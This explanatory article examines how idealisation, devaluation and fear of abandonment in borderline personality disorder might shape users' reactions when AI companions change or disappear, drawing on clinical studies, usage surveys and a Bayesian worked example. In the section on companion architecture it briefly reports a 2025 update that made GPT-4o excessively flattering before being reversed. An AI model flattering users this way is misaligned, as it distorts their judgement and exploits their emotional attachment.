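# Idealisation and devaluation in borderline personality disorder, and how users react when AI companions change or disappear

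## Borderline personality disorder and AI companions: what the reader needs to know

Borderline personality disorder is a psychiatric diagnosis for people whose relationships, self-image and emotions are unstable, who act impulsively and who intensely fear abandonment. They often see someone close to them as entirely good (idealisation) and then as entirely bad or worthless (devaluation). An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for an ongoing emotional relationship, either a product built for the purpose, such as Replika or Character.AI, or a general assistant such as ChatGPT. The company that runs it can change or withdraw it, and since 2023 several companies have done so, which evidently distressed some users.

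*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a national US survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 39% of people who use AI for social or emotional purposes agreed that it understands them better than most people do. Suppose a user who has called a chatbot the only one who understands them finds its replies short and cold after an update. A clinician who knows borderline personality disorder would probably expect this user to take the coldness as a personal rejection and turn on a companion they had praised the day before, or to go to great lengths to get the old one back. It is an open question whether users behave like this, and whether the reaction is stronger in people with more pronounced borderline traits (the features of the disorder, measured by degree in anyone, with or without the diagnosis).

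### The diagnosis

Doctors diagnose the disorder from nine criteria in the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, and a person must meet at least five. The Merck Manuals, a medical reference work, put them in plain language, roughly as follows:

- desperate efforts to avoid abandonment, whether the threat is real or imagined
- intense, unstable relationships that alternate between idealising and devaluing the other person
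- a self-image that keeps changing
- impulsive behaviour in at least two areas that could do the person harm, such as reckless driving or binge eating
- repeated suicidal behaviour or self-injury
- rapid changes of mood, which usually last a few hours
- a chronic feeling of emptiness
- inappropriately intense anger, or trouble controlling it
- passing paranoid thoughts or a sense of unreality under stress

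The symptoms must also have lasted at least two years in adults, or one year in anyone under 18, according to *What we have learned about early detection and intervention*, a research review of the disorder in young people. Two weeks of distress after a software update, however severe, cannot meet the criteria on its own.

Two of the nine criteria matter most here. In the Merck Manuals' example of the relationship criterion, someone idealises a new acquaintance, spends a great deal of time with them and shares everything, then suddenly feels that the acquaintance does not care enough and belittles them or becomes angry. Clinicians call it splitting when a person keeps the good and bad views of someone apart instead of combining them into one mixed view. The person's attitude can also swing back, because it depends on how available and supportive the other seems at that moment.

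The abandonment criterion covers how a person with borderline personality disorder reacts when someone important seems about to leave. Even a few minutes' lateness or a cancelled plan can make them panicky or furious, because they attribute it to how the other person feels about them and overlook ordinary explanations. They can take a cancelled plan to mean that they are bad. They might interpret a change in a chatbot the same way, even though an update reaches thousands of users at once for reasons unrelated to any one of them.

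Not everyone with the diagnosis has these features. *Sociodemographic and clinical predictors in patients with borderline personality disorder*, a 12-month follow-up study, reports 256 symptom combinations that reach the threshold of five. Of these, 29 include neither the relationship criterion nor the abandonment criterion, because a person can meet five of the other seven. The same study describes a proposed subtype of patients with little fear of abandonment and a good deal of paranoia and dissociation. Knowing that someone has the diagnosis is therefore not enough to predict how they will react to being left.

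Some psychiatrists would drop the diagnosis altogether. Mulder and Tyrer (2023), in *Borderline personality disorder*, argue that the term lacks any specificity and that its criteria describe fluctuating symptoms and behaviour, whereas a personality disorder should consist of lasting dispositions. If they are right, predictions about "people with borderline personality disorder" rest on a poor category, but the objection doesn't apply to predictions about particular traits, such as fear of abandonment, because researchers can measure those traits in anybody.

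Estimates of the disorder's prevalence vary with the method. Ramos Suárez, Martínez and Jiménez (2025), in *Community prevalence of borderline personality disorder and associated sociodemographic factors*, give about 1–2% of the general population. *Psychometric Evaluation of the Borderline Personality Disorder Checklist* cites a systematic review that found a rate of 1.9% in adults, and puts the rate among psychiatric patients at 12–22%. The Merck Manuals give a higher figure for the United States, 3–6%.

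Clinicians used to consider the disorder chronic. They now accept that it generally improves with age, according to *Borderline personality*, a review of how psychiatry should classify it. The longest study of adults began in 1992 at McLean Hospital in Massachusetts. *Sustained Symptomatic Remission and Recovery and Their Loss Among Patients* (Zanarini, Frankenburg and colleagues, 2024) reports on 290 inpatients there, whom the researchers set out to interview every two years for 24 years. Remission meant no longer meeting the criteria for at least two years. Within ten years, 91% had a remission, and by the end everyone had. For 77%, a remission lasted twelve years. Patients relapsed after 40% of two-year remissions and 11% of twelve-year remissions.

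Recovery was harder to reach than remission. Zanarini and colleagues counted people as recovered only if they were in remission, worked or studied full-time, and had at least one emotionally sustaining relationship with a friend or partner. Only 60% stayed recovered for two years, and 59% of those later lost their recovery. These patients had been ill enough to need hospital care, so people with milder cases may do better.

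Younger patients also change quickly. *Prediction of Non‐Remission in a 5‐Year Follow‐Up of Borderline Personality Disorder* followed adolescents for five years, over which the share meeting the relationship criterion fell from 88% to 26% and the share meeting the abandonment criterion fell from 66% to 34%. A user who mentions an old diagnosis in a forum may well have stopped meeting the criteria years ago.

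### Attachment

Attachment theory began as an account of the bond between infants and their caregivers, and psychologists later extended it to adults. An attachment figure is someone or something a person turns to for comfort and safety, and whose absence distresses them. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a Harvard Business School working paper, describes four markers of this bond. People try to stay close to the figure, feel sadness, grief and longing when separated from it, turn to it for comfort when something goes wrong (a "safe haven"), and gain enough confidence from its support to explore and act on their own (a "secure base"). For example, a toddler in a park may wander off to the slide while a parent is in sight, run back after a fall, stay close for a while, and cry if the parent steps out of view.

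Researchers disagree about whether AI companions qualify as attachment figures. De Freitas argues that users display all four markers of attachment, citing interviews with 14 daily Replika users and experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness. He concedes that the evidence for the secure base is the most tentative. Onour Impram and Attila Szabo took a more sceptical view in their review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* that they think researchers have used the word "attachment" loosely and that the studies do not show it in the strict sense.

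When a user's chatbot turns cold after an update, the relevant marker of attachment is distress at separation. A user might grieve for a companion even if it never made them more confident in the rest of their life. People feel this distress when they lose an attachment figure whether or not they have a disorder, so a clinician can infer little about borderline personality from seeing it after an update.

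### What an AI companion is made of

Users meet one character, but the software behind it has several parts, and a company can change them separately.

The first is the underlying model, a large language model that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue a conversation. *LLM Chatbot-Creation Approaches* (2025) describes it as the engine that interprets what the user writes and generates the reply. When a company replaces it, the companion can keep its name and picture while its wording, humour and warmth change. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists such changes across the industry, including Character.AI's new model PipSqueak 2. Users complained that their characters had become repetitive, less conversational and inconsistent with their earlier personalities. A change can also make a model too warm. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then a model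 in ChatGPT, so flattering that OpenAI reversed it within days.

A companion also has persona instructions, a text that tells the model what character to play. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) prints a set for a voice companion. They tell the model to be warm and witty, to admit to being an AI, and to treat every call as the first, with no "welcome back" or hint of an earlier conversation. Rewriting a few such sentences takes little effort and gives the user a different companion on the same model. *The Living Library* (2026) describes a historical character for the Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library whose voice a curator can adjust without touching the code, with effect from the next session.

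AI companions use stored memory to continue a relationship from one conversation to the next. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) describes a design in which the software saves each exchange while the user is talking. When the user is away, it extracts longer-term memories and a profile of the user's personality, and combines them with those it already has. Similar memories may merge, and new ones may overwrite old ones. The companion therefore relies on a summary of past conversations that the software keeps revising, even if the company changes nothing.

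Better memory seems to make a better companion. In *ZifaMem*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that scores for emotional intelligence were 11.4% higher with organised memories of this kind than with the full raw transcript, though another language model gave the scores and several of the researchers work for the firm that makes the system. When the companion app Chai tried limiting the visible chat history to the last 14 days, users objected, saying that they revisited and resumed older conversations.

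Safety filters restrict what the user can say and what the companion can answer, or pass the conversation to another model. ChatGPT began to redirect some sensitive conversations, particularly those involving emotional distress, to models that OpenAI considered better suited to them. Some users complained that this interrupted established conversations and took them away from the model they preferred. In terms of attachment theory, the change disrupted the companion's role as a safe haven, because it replaced the familiar model just when the user had come for comfort.

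The interface, meaning the app, website or voice through which the user reaches the companion, usually matters least. When SpicyChat lost its iPhone app, users grumbled about having to move to the website, but their companions were the same there.

*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (Ru, 2026) proposes a theory of why some changes to a companion seem minor to users while others make it feel like a stranger. In this theory, users recognise a companion by its look and voice, its habitual behaviour, and their shared history, but they do not weigh these equally, so an in-joke may matter more than a face. If too much of what matters is gone, the user feels that it is no longer the same companion, which is called identity discontinuity. Ru developed the theory mainly for long-lived robots and presents it as a set of conjectures to be tested, but it fits the complaints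 about PipSqueak 2, where companions kept their names and faces but behaved differently.

### How many people use them

Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend on what counts as a companion. The Elon survey (Rainie and Husser, 2026) used a wide definition and found that 27% of online American adults had used AI for at least one social, emotional or personal purpose in the previous six months. It covered 1,000 such users in May 2026, of whom 66% had used AI for simple entertainment and 9% for romantic chat. Of the 1,000, 31% considered their chatbot a friend. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot and 36% would not miss it at all. ChatGPT had been used by 83% and Character.AI by 8%, so a decision about a general assistant can affect many more people than one about a dedicated companion app.

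Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked more narrowly about companions on platforms such as Replika and Character.AI. In their December 2025 sample of 2,002 British adults, 20.2% had tried one, though almost a third of those had done so only once or twice and 7.6% used one daily. Use is more common among young people. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world, a third of whom said they had an AI companion. About 93% also had at least one strong friendship in person, which suggests that most had someone else to turn to.

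Most attached users do not have borderline personality disorder. As a rough calculation, if 27% of American adults online use AI in these ways and 24% of those users would miss it a lot, about 6.5% of adults online are strongly attached. With a prevalence of 2%, people with the disorder would make up less than a third of that group even if all of them belonged to it. Even at 6%, one of the higher American estimates, more than half of all people with the disorder would have to be strongly attached to a chatbot to make up a majority of the group.

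People with the disorder may still be over-represented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites studies in which existing vulnerabilities tended to lead to heavier use of AI, but it finds no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a systematic review of research on altered and discontinued companions, similarly finds associations between disruption, earlier vulnerability and reported distress, but no proof that one causes another.

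The comparison with borderline personality disorder is a hypothesis to test. It would gain support if users went from praising a companion to despising it after a change, and if this shift were greater in users with stronger borderline traits. If most users mourned the old version and asked for it back, attachment theory alone would explain the reaction.

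## How idealisation and devaluation work, and what they predict

Clinicians disagree about why people with borderline personality disorder swing between idealising and devaluing someone close to them, and their explanations imply different triggers. If only signs of rejection trigger the swing, an AI companion that turns cold after an update should provoke it, but a price rise should not. The price rise might be enough if any strong emotion can trigger it.

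### Five explanations of the swing

The psychoanalyst Otto Kernberg explained the swing as a defence. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* (Story, Smith and colleagues, 2023) traces this account to object-relations theory, in which an "object" is anything a person becomes attached to. According to the theory, an infant does not yet see a parent as one lasting person, and experiences only separate states of extreme satisfaction and extreme frustration. As the child grows, it combines these into a picture of a single parent with good and bad qualities, so it can be furious with its mother and still expect her to be kind tomorrow.

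Kernberg proposed that people with borderline personality disorder never fully complete this step. In his view, they have unusually strong aggressive impulses, either innate or caused by too much frustration in childhood, which threaten to destroy their good images of themselves and other people. They protect the good images by keeping them separate from the bad ones. They may also attribute their own anger to the other person, who then seems hostile. De Panfilis, Riva and colleagues (2015), in *When Social Inclusion Is Not Enough*, add that on this view the person openly mistrusts others but still hopes for someone who will care for them perfectly. Ordinary friendliness can hurt, because accepting it would mean giving up that hope. On this account, the swing comes when someone disappoints the hope, or when stress brings back the old split images. The theory is hard to test because infants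 can't report what they feel. Studies of older children give it some indirect support, since preschoolers describe emotions in all-or-nothing terms before they learn to recognise mixed ones.

Cognitive therapists think that people with the disorder hold all-or-nothing beliefs, such as "If I trust someone I'll be abused or abandoned", often because of early trauma. When an event resembles what the person fears, it activates one of these beliefs, and they see the other party in extreme, oversimplified terms, which psychologists call dichotomous thinking. This explanation does not require hidden aggression or a psychological defence. A user who believes that everyone eventually leaves might take a maintenance notice as the first sign that their AI companion is leaving too.

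Marsha Linehan, the psychologist who developed dialectical behaviour therapy, based her model of the disorder on emotion. As *From childhood trauma to functional impairment in borderline personality disorder* summarises it, some people by temperament react easily and strongly and calm down slowly. If their caregivers also dismiss or punish their feelings, they do not learn to manage those feelings. Linehan thought they could still learn the missing skills in therapy, according to *The Pathogenesis and Treatment of Emotion Dysregulation in Borderline Personality Disorder*. In this model, extreme judgements accompany extreme emotions, so a user already upset about work could presumably turn on a companion that has hardly changed. Experiments on the emotional vulnerability in her model have produced conflicting results, according to *A comprehensive evaluation of emotional responsiveness in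 borderline personality disorder*.

The psychiatrist John Gunderson stressed how sensitive patients with borderline personality disorder are to the way others treat them. De Panfilis and colleagues recount the cycle he described. Patients feel mistreated and search desperately for someone who will make up for the care they have missed. They idealise that person as a "savior" and may draw them into a rescuing role. Nobody can meet such expectations for long. When the saviour seems to care less than the patient had hoped, idealisation turns to devaluation, the relationship fails, and the patient feels mistreated again. The patient then resumes the search and is likely to find a new saviour.

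Peter Fonagy and Anthony Bateman based their explanation on mentalising, the ability to understand one's own and other people's behaviour in terms of feelings, thoughts and intentions. Everyone loses this ability at times. *Mentalization-Based Treatment* describes robust mentalising as the ability to keep mentalising under stress and to recover fairly fast after a lapse. People with borderline personality disorder lose the ability quickly when tension mounts in a close relationship and regain it with difficulty, according to *Recent evidence-based developments in the treatment of DID*, a review of treatments for dissociative identity disorder. They may then treat their thoughts as facts, so that someone who feels rejected by a short reply no longer considers that it might not be a rejection.

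Tests of mentalising outside such moments have had mixed results. *Potential epigenetic mechanisms in psychotherapy* cites one study that found a deficit only in patients who had been abused as children, and others in which patients mentalised better than average. It suggests that the deficit may appear only in attachment relationships, when emotions are strong. If so, a questionnaire that a user fills in calmly, weeks after an update, could miss it.

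On all of these accounts, a companion that suddenly becomes cold would probably set off the swing from idealisation to devaluation. The accounts differ over changes that are annoying but impersonal. When SpicyChat lost its iPhone app, the characters stayed the same and seemed no less caring. Gunderson's account gives no reason to expect users to devalue their companions after that, but Linehan's does if the inconvenience upset them enough.

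### Evidence for extreme judgements

Veen and Arntz (2000), in *Multidimensional dichotomous thinking characterizes borderline personality disorder*, tested for dichotomous thinking by showing film clips to 16 patients with the disorder, 12 patients with anxious (Cluster C) personality disorders and 15 people without a disorder. Participants rated each character by marking a point on lines between opposite traits, and marks closer to the ends counted as more extreme. Borderline patients gave more extreme ratings than both other groups for clips on themes that the researchers considered specific to the disorder, but not for other emotional clips or neutral ones.

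Their ratings were extreme in both directions at once. A patient might rate the same character as highly reliable and highly jealous, which is not splitting in the sense of "all good" or "all bad". The format may have encouraged this by asking about many traits separately. Story and colleagues cite a follow-up in which the same groups described the characters in their own words. The borderline patients' descriptions were more polarised than the others' and covered fewer kinds of emotion, as the theory of splitting predicts. Forum posts are more like these free descriptions than the ratings, so they may make users' opinions look more split than a detailed questionnaire would.

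Later experiments did not settle the matter. Napolitano and McKay (2007) repeated the study with 16 people in each of three groups and added pleasant scenes to see whether these could also provoke extreme judgements. *Neither Dichotomous nor Split, but Schema-Related Negative Interpersonal Evaluations Characterize Borderline Patients* (Sieswerda, Barnow and colleagues, 2013) found no evidence of dichotomous thinking or splitting when 18 borderline patients, 16 Cluster C patients and 17 people without a disorder judged 16 film characters. The borderline patients were instead more negative, and they differed most from the other groups in their poor opinion of caring characters in intimate situations.

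This counts against the idea that people with the disorder will idealise a kind, attentive chatbot, because the patients distrusted the kind of character that a companion usually plays. But the theories concern people on whom the patient depends, and a viewer does not depend on a film character. Each study also had fewer than 20 patients, so chance may account for some of the disagreement.

In their 2012 diary study, *From Negative to Positive and Back Again*, Coifman, Berenson and colleagues prompted adults with borderline personality disorder and healthy adults at up to five random moments a day for 21 days. Each time, participants reported positive and negative features of their feelings and relationships. The researchers then calculated polarity, or how far the positive and negative reports excluded each other. Someone who reported only closeness to a partner at noon and only irritation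 at six would score high, while someone who reported both at once would score low.

In *From negative to positive and back again*, people with borderline personality disorder had more polarised experiences of both their relationships and their feelings than healthy people did. The polarity increased during heightened interpersonal stress, which fits both Gunderson's account and the one based on mentalising. The study is better evidence for the swing between idealisation and devaluation than the film studies, because its data come from daily life. But because the comparison group was healthy, it cannot show whether the pattern is specific to this disorder.

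Some features of borderline personality disorder also appear in other disorders. Snir, Bar-Kalifa and colleagues ran a three-week diary study of 152 adults with borderline personality disorder, avoidant personality disorder or neither. In *Affective Instability as a Clinical Feature of Avoidant Personality Disorder*, they treat unstable emotion as a feature of the avoidant disorder too. Story and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants guessed which of two cards would win after a face on the screen looked towards one of them. Patients with borderline personality disorder and patients with schizophrenia both gave more weight to the face than healthy people did.

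### Rejection, and inclusion that feels like it

Several studies link rejection to distress in people with the disorder or with pronounced borderline traits. De Panfilis and colleagues include among these a 2011 paper by Berenson and colleagues, who coined the phrase "rejection-rage contingency" for the tendency to respond to rejection with rage. These studies do not establish whether people with the disorder overreact to real rejection or see rejection where there is none.

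De Panfilis and colleagues tested this with Cyberball, a computer game in which participants throw a ball to two other players. Participants believe the other players are people online, but the computer controls them. The researchers recruited 61 patients with the disorder and 61 healthy people of similar age and sex, and randomly assigned them to one of three versions. In the ostracism version, participants got the ball twice at the start and never again. In the fair version, they got it about a third of the time. In the over-inclusion version, they got about 45% of the throws, because after the first two passes the other players threw only to them.

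Patients reported more anger, anxiety, sadness and similar emotions than healthy participants, both after ostracism and after a fair game. Their negative emotions fell to about the healthy level only when the other players favoured them, and anxiety accounted for most of the fall. Patients estimated how often they received the ball about as accurately as everyone else, so misjudging the game does not explain why they felt worse after fair treatment.

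The researchers propose that patients unconsciously expect extreme inclusion, so a fair share disappoints them. They also suggest, more simply, that patients may watch for small signs of rejection and feel relieved when there is no doubt that they are included. Either explanation would suggest that an AI companion suits them unusually well, because it answers every message, usually at once, and never turns to someone else in front of the user. Yet even the over-included patients felt less close to the other players than healthy participants did, which suggests that constant attention may calm someone without making them feel connected.

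Each version also had only 18 to 22 participants from each group, too few to detect a small remaining difference after over-inclusion. The study had no comparison group with another disorder, and the researchers note that people with low self-esteem or high sensitivity to rejection react similarly. Earlier Cyberball studies are inconsistent. Some that looked only at exclusion found no greater overall negative emotion in borderline patients than in healthy people, while others found that patients felt worse even before the game began. An experimenter can easily mistake existing low mood for a reaction to the game, and someone reading a user's posts after an update can just as easily mistake it for a reaction to the update.

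### Repairing a damaged relationship

Crowell (2016), in *Biting the hand that feeds*, notes that many researchers study only the person with the disorder and neglect the people around them. King-Casas, Sharp and colleagues (2008), in *The Rupture and Repair of Cooperation in Borderline Personality Disorder*, used an economic game that lets researchers observe both sides. An investor begins each round with $20 and can send any part of it to a trustee. The amount sent is tripled, and the trustee decides how much to return. If the investor sends all $20 and the trustee returns half of the resulting $60, each ends up with $30. If the trustee keeps everything, the investor will probably send less next time.

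Healthy investors played ten rounds with either one of 55 trustees who had the disorder or one of 38 healthy trustees. They sent similar amounts to both groups in the first five rounds, but much less to the trustees with the disorder in the last five. To check that the investors paired with those trustees were not just less cooperative, the researchers had another 68 healthy people play against a computer that imitated either group of trustees. The computer's imitation of the borderline style of play was enough to break down cooperation.

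Healthy trustees did better largely because they knew how to win back a wary partner. After an investment of $5 or less, they were almost twice as likely as trustees with the disorder to return at least as much as the investor had sent. King-Casas and colleagues call this coaxing. Coaxing cost the trustee money at the time, but investors sent larger sums for up to four rounds afterwards.

Brain scans suggested a reason. In healthy trustees, activity in the anterior insula, a region that responds to violations of social norms, rose as the investment got smaller. In trustees with the disorder, it did not vary consistently with the investment, though it did vary with how much they gave back. These trustees also reported less trust in other people on a questionnaire. The researchers concluded that these patients expect little from others, so a low offer does not violate their expectations. Preti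 and colleagues (2026) also describe pervasive disruptions of trust in the disorder.

This seems to contradict the Cyberball study, in which patients seemed to expect more than a fair share. Kernberg's followers could reply that both findings are true, since they believe patients openly expect to be let down but unconsciously hope for perfect care. A simpler explanation is that one study measured emotion after a ball game and the other measured how patients handled money. Neither study involved a partner whom the patient already loved or needed.

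In the trust game, players with the disorder made fewer attempts at repair than healthy players. This also casts doubt on whether people with the disorder would try desperately to keep an AI companion, as the abandonment criterion suggests. But the players had met their partner only for the game and stood to lose only a few dollars. Studies of patients whose therapist goes away are closer to the situation of an attached user.

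### A model of sudden switches

The theories describe how views of another person can be extreme and can flip, but they don't explain how badly that person must behave before a view flips, or why the new view lasts. To answer these questions, Story and colleagues built a mathematical model of how someone infers what another person is like from that person's behaviour.

The main example is a friend who is late for coffee. The friend may not want to come, or the metro may have broken down. The person waiting sees only the lateness and perhaps some transport news, and has to work out the friend's intention and the circumstances. News of a breakdown makes it less likely that the friend is unwilling, because the breakdown explains the lateness.

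The calculation uses Bayes' theorem. The probability of an explanation after an event is its probability beforehand, multiplied by how likely the event would be if the explanation were true, and divided by the overall probability of the event. If a friend is rarely unwilling and the metro often breaks down, a metro breakdown is the more probable explanation.

The model adds a longer-term judgement about what kind of person the friend is, which can take three forms. In the "Integrated" view, the friend's intentions can range from bad to good, and experience gradually changes what the person waiting expects. In the "Good" and "Bad" views, the friend's intentions are almost always at one extreme. Experience can change how often someone uses these two views, but it doesn't make the views less extreme.

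Two numbers determine a person's starting weights. The degree of splitting sets the combined weight of the two extreme views, "Bad" and "Good", and the second number sets the share of that weight that goes to "Bad". Someone with a splitting value of 0.2, divided equally, starts with 0.1 on "Bad", 0.1 on "Good" and 0.8 on "Integrated". If the splitting value is zero, all the weight is on "Integrated".

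Story and colleagues then simulated how such people would respond to 48 meetings with someone whose behaviour gradually changed. With no splitting, the simulated person's opinion followed the behaviour smoothly. When they gave "Bad" a small starting weight of 0.075 and "Good" none, the opinion still followed the behaviour at first. But once the behaviour became bad enough, the simulated person concluded that the other was bad and remained pessimistic after the behaviour had improved. A larger starting weight made this switch happen sooner.

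To produce full swings, the researchers removed the integrated view and left only the two extremes. The simulated person began by seeing the other as good and excused mediocre behaviour until the other did something inexcusable. The simulated person then suspected an ulterior motive behind every kindness, even kindness that would earlier have convinced them that the other was good. Only extremely good behaviour restored the first opinion. The same act can therefore count for or against someone, depending on which view is active.

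The model explains this without assuming a psychological defence. Someone firmly convinced that a friend is good has reason to look for another explanation when the friend behaves badly, just as a good student can reasonably blame one poor mark on a bad night. The trouble comes from starting with views that are too extreme and too certain. The model also suggests how both Gunderson's sensitive patients and these long, stubborn phases could occur. People who rarely blame circumstances would react to each change in a friend's behaviour and swing often, while people who readily blame circumstances would keep one view for longer.

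In the simulations, reliable information about outside causes largely stopped the simulated person from blaming the other's character when the degree of splitting was low. When splitting was higher, the simulated person did not believe the information once they had turned against the other. In the lateness example, they would think the friend had invented the train delay. A company that announces a change of model may reassure some users in this way, but the users most likely to devalue their companion would also be the most likely to dismiss the announcement as an excuse.

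To test the model on real people, Story and colleagues used data from an experiment that Siegel and colleagues published in 2020. Participants watched two characters choose, 48 times each, between more money for themselves and fewer painful electric shocks for a third person. One character tended to choose the money and the other tended to choose fewer shocks. Participants rated how nasty or nice each character was at the start and after every three choices. Twenty participants had borderline personality disorder, 23 had the diagnosis and had completed treatment in a therapeutic community, and 102 did not have the diagnosis.

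The model fitted the ratings better with all three views than with only the integrated view or only the extremes. This was true of people with and without the disorder, so some splitting seems to be normal. Untreated patients had a significantly higher estimated degree of splitting than people without the diagnosis, and were also more pessimistic. Of the weight on the two extreme views, 47% went to "Bad" among untreated patients, compared with 30% among people without the diagnosis. Treated patients fell in between, but the difference between them and untreated patients was not statistically significant.

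These results support extreme starting views, but sudden switches between idealisation and devaluation remain a prediction of the model. Both characters had fixed preferences, so no participant had to cope with a good character turning bad. The data also did not allow a reliable estimate of each participant's tendency to blame circumstances, which makes the phases last in the simulations.

### A worked example with a chatbot

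A simpler calculation, with an invented user and invented numbers, shows how a couple of messages can reverse an opinion. The user assumes that the companion either is good and cares about them or is bad and does not. They are 95% sure that it is good. They think a good companion would give a cold reply 5% of the time and a bad one 60% of the time.

Then the companion gives a cold reply. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it is bad becomes

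(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.03 ÷ 0.0775 ≈ 0.39.

If the next reply is also cold, the user repeats the calculation with 0.39 instead of 0.05 and gets about 0.88. After two cold replies, the user has gone from being nearly certain that the companion is good to strongly believing that it is bad.

Another user has a graded view and keeps a rough idea of how often the companion is cold, instead of judging it good or bad. So far, 3 of its 40 replies have been cold, or 7.5%. After another cold reply the figure is 4 of 41, or 9.8%, and after a second it is 5 of 42, or 11.9%. The two users start with almost the same expectation but soon differ widely.

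| Cold replies in a row | Two-view user: probability that the companion is bad | Two-view user: chance that the next reply is cold | Graded user: chance that the next reply is cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 8% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 26% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 54% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.99 | 59% | 14% |

It takes longer to win the first user back. A warm reply is weaker evidence than a cold one, because even a bad companion would be warm 40% of the time. After two cold replies, the user needs three warm ones before "good" is again more likely than not, and six to be as sure as they were at the start.

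Excuses delay the switch, as in Story and colleagues' model. If the user thought that even a good companion would be cold 30% of the time, perhaps because its servers are busy, "bad" would become more likely than "good" only after five cold replies in a row. The calculation also treats each cold reply as separate evidence, but a single update may have caused them all, which is a third explanation the user could consider.

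Both users calculate correctly, and the calculation involves no emotion. The first user changes their mind so fast because they assume there are only two kinds of companion. Anyone might think like this for a while, with or without a disorder, so one abrupt change of opinion after an update is weak evidence of borderline traits.

### Five predictions

If the clinical account applies to AI companions, vulnerable users should react to a disruption (a change by the company that alters, restricts or ends the relationship) in the following ways:

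1. Before the change, they see the companion as all good.
2. After the change, they see the same companion as all bad.
3. They make urgent efforts to undo the loss.
4. If the company restores the companion, they idealise it again, and if not, they idealise a substitute.
5. Their reactions are stronger the more pronounced their borderline traits are, even when they are no more attached to the companion than other users and spend no more hours with it.

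Affectionate posts alone can't confirm the first prediction, because people often praise things they are fond of. An idealising user would deny the companion's faults or explain them away, for example by blaming themselves when it forgets a birthday. Gunderson's account supports this prediction, as does the relief patients felt when Cyberball players gave them more than a fair share of the throws. The film study by Sieswerda and colleagues suggests the opposite, because patients were suspicious of caring characters, so some users with the disorder may never trust the companion enough to idealise it.

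The second prediction holds only if the user comes to see the companion itself as worthless or cruel, and perhaps decides that its earlier kindness was fake. Someone who is furious with the company but still loves the companion has not devalued it. Neither has someone who calls the new version an impostor and misses the old one, since they still idealise the companion they lost.

Anger may also depend on how clear the rejection is. *Rejection sensitivity and symptom severity in patients with borderline personality disorder* reports that people who strongly expected rejection became more aggressive when it was ambiguous, while people who were very anxious about it withdrew most when it was obvious. A companion that becomes slightly colder might therefore provoke more hostility than one that shuts down. Users who withdraw may stop posting, so a researcher who reads only forums would miss them.

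Urgent efforts to undo the loss might include begging the companion to remember, trying one prompt after another to restore its old manner, or writing to the company every day. This prediction follows directly from the abandonment criterion, although the trust game gives some reason to doubt it. Anyone may try to regain closeness to a lost attachment figure, so such efforts alone cannot distinguish borderline traits from ordinary attachment. Their intensity and duration would be more informative.

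The fourth prediction of the clinical account is that the user will again see no faults in the old companion when it returns, or will see none in a new one soon after meeting it. Most people are pleased to get back something they miss, and many eventually find a replacement, so those reactions alone would not confirm the prediction. According to the model of Story and colleagues, a partial restoration might not be enough, because someone who has concluded that the companion is bad would explain away a modest improvement and change their mind only if it became exceptionally kind.

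Testing the fifth prediction requires questionnaires, because researchers cannot measure borderline traits from a few angry posts. They would need to assess users' borderline traits, attachment to the companion and hours of use, ideally before the change, and then compare users with similar attachment and hours but different levels of borderline traits. They should also measure low self-esteem and general sensitivity to rejection. Otherwise, they might attribute a reaction to borderline traits when it is just as common in insecure people without them.

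## When a therapist is away or leaves

A patient who has seen the same therapist every week for a year has much more at stake than a player in the trust game. Like an AI companion, a therapist is available largely on terms set by someone else. Sessions last a fixed time, therapists take holidays and change jobs, and clinics end treatment after a set number of months. Patients' reactions to these absences are therefore a useful human baseline for users' reactions to a disruption.

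### Intolerance of aloneness

John Gunderson thought that the core deficit in borderline personality disorder was intolerance of aloneness, an inability to bear being alone with one's own thoughts and feelings. His *The borderline patient's intolerance of aloneness* (1996) draws on more than 9,000 hours of therapy and 500 consultations with borderline patients, together with attachment theory and earlier studies. *Early experience, structural dissociation, and emotional dysregulation in borderline personality disorder* summarises the explanation that these patients cannot call to mind a calming image of someone who cares for them because their early attachments failed. Most people can miss a friend who is abroad and still feel sure of the friendship. Someone who can't do this has to keep checking, so they cling, ask for help and monitor how close the other person is.

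Empirical studies support some of this. *Measuring the shadows*, a systematic review of chronic emptiness in borderline personality disorder, reports that people with the diagnosis feel alone more often and more severely than people with neurotic disorders, an older term for anxiety and similar conditions. In one study it covers, being alone triggered every symptom of the disorder except self-harm. In another, a ten-year study, intolerance of being alone was the slowest interpersonal symptom to remit. A user who no longer meets the diagnostic criteria might therefore still find it very hard when an AI companion disappears.

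Intolerance of being alone was once a diagnostic criterion for borderline personality disorder. According to *Development and validation of an experience of time alone scale*, it distinguished the disorder from others better than many criteria did, but the DSM-IV committee voted to remove it because some members wanted criteria that did not depend on a theory. A questionnaire based only on the current criteria could miss it, so researchers testing the fifth prediction, about borderline traits, should measure it separately.

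### Four states

Gunderson's account also covers how patients' behaviour changes with the availability of the person they depend on. Greiner, Charbon and colleagues (2024), in *The Interpersonal Hypersensitivity Formulation of Good Psychiatric Management as a Psychoeducational Intervention*, describe the version that they teach to patients and nurses on a crisis ward in Geneva. It has four states:

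| State | How the other person seems | What the patient typically does | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | Caring and available | Idealises them, complies, watches for signs of rejection | Talking and trying out new ideas |
| Threatened | About to withdraw | Insults and devalues them, or falls silent | Staying, and asking what felt threatening |
| Alone | Gone | Acts impulsively, becomes suspicious or feels unreal | Practical help from other people |
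| Despairing | No longer a possible source of comfort | Stops responding to offers of help | A safe place, such as a hospital |

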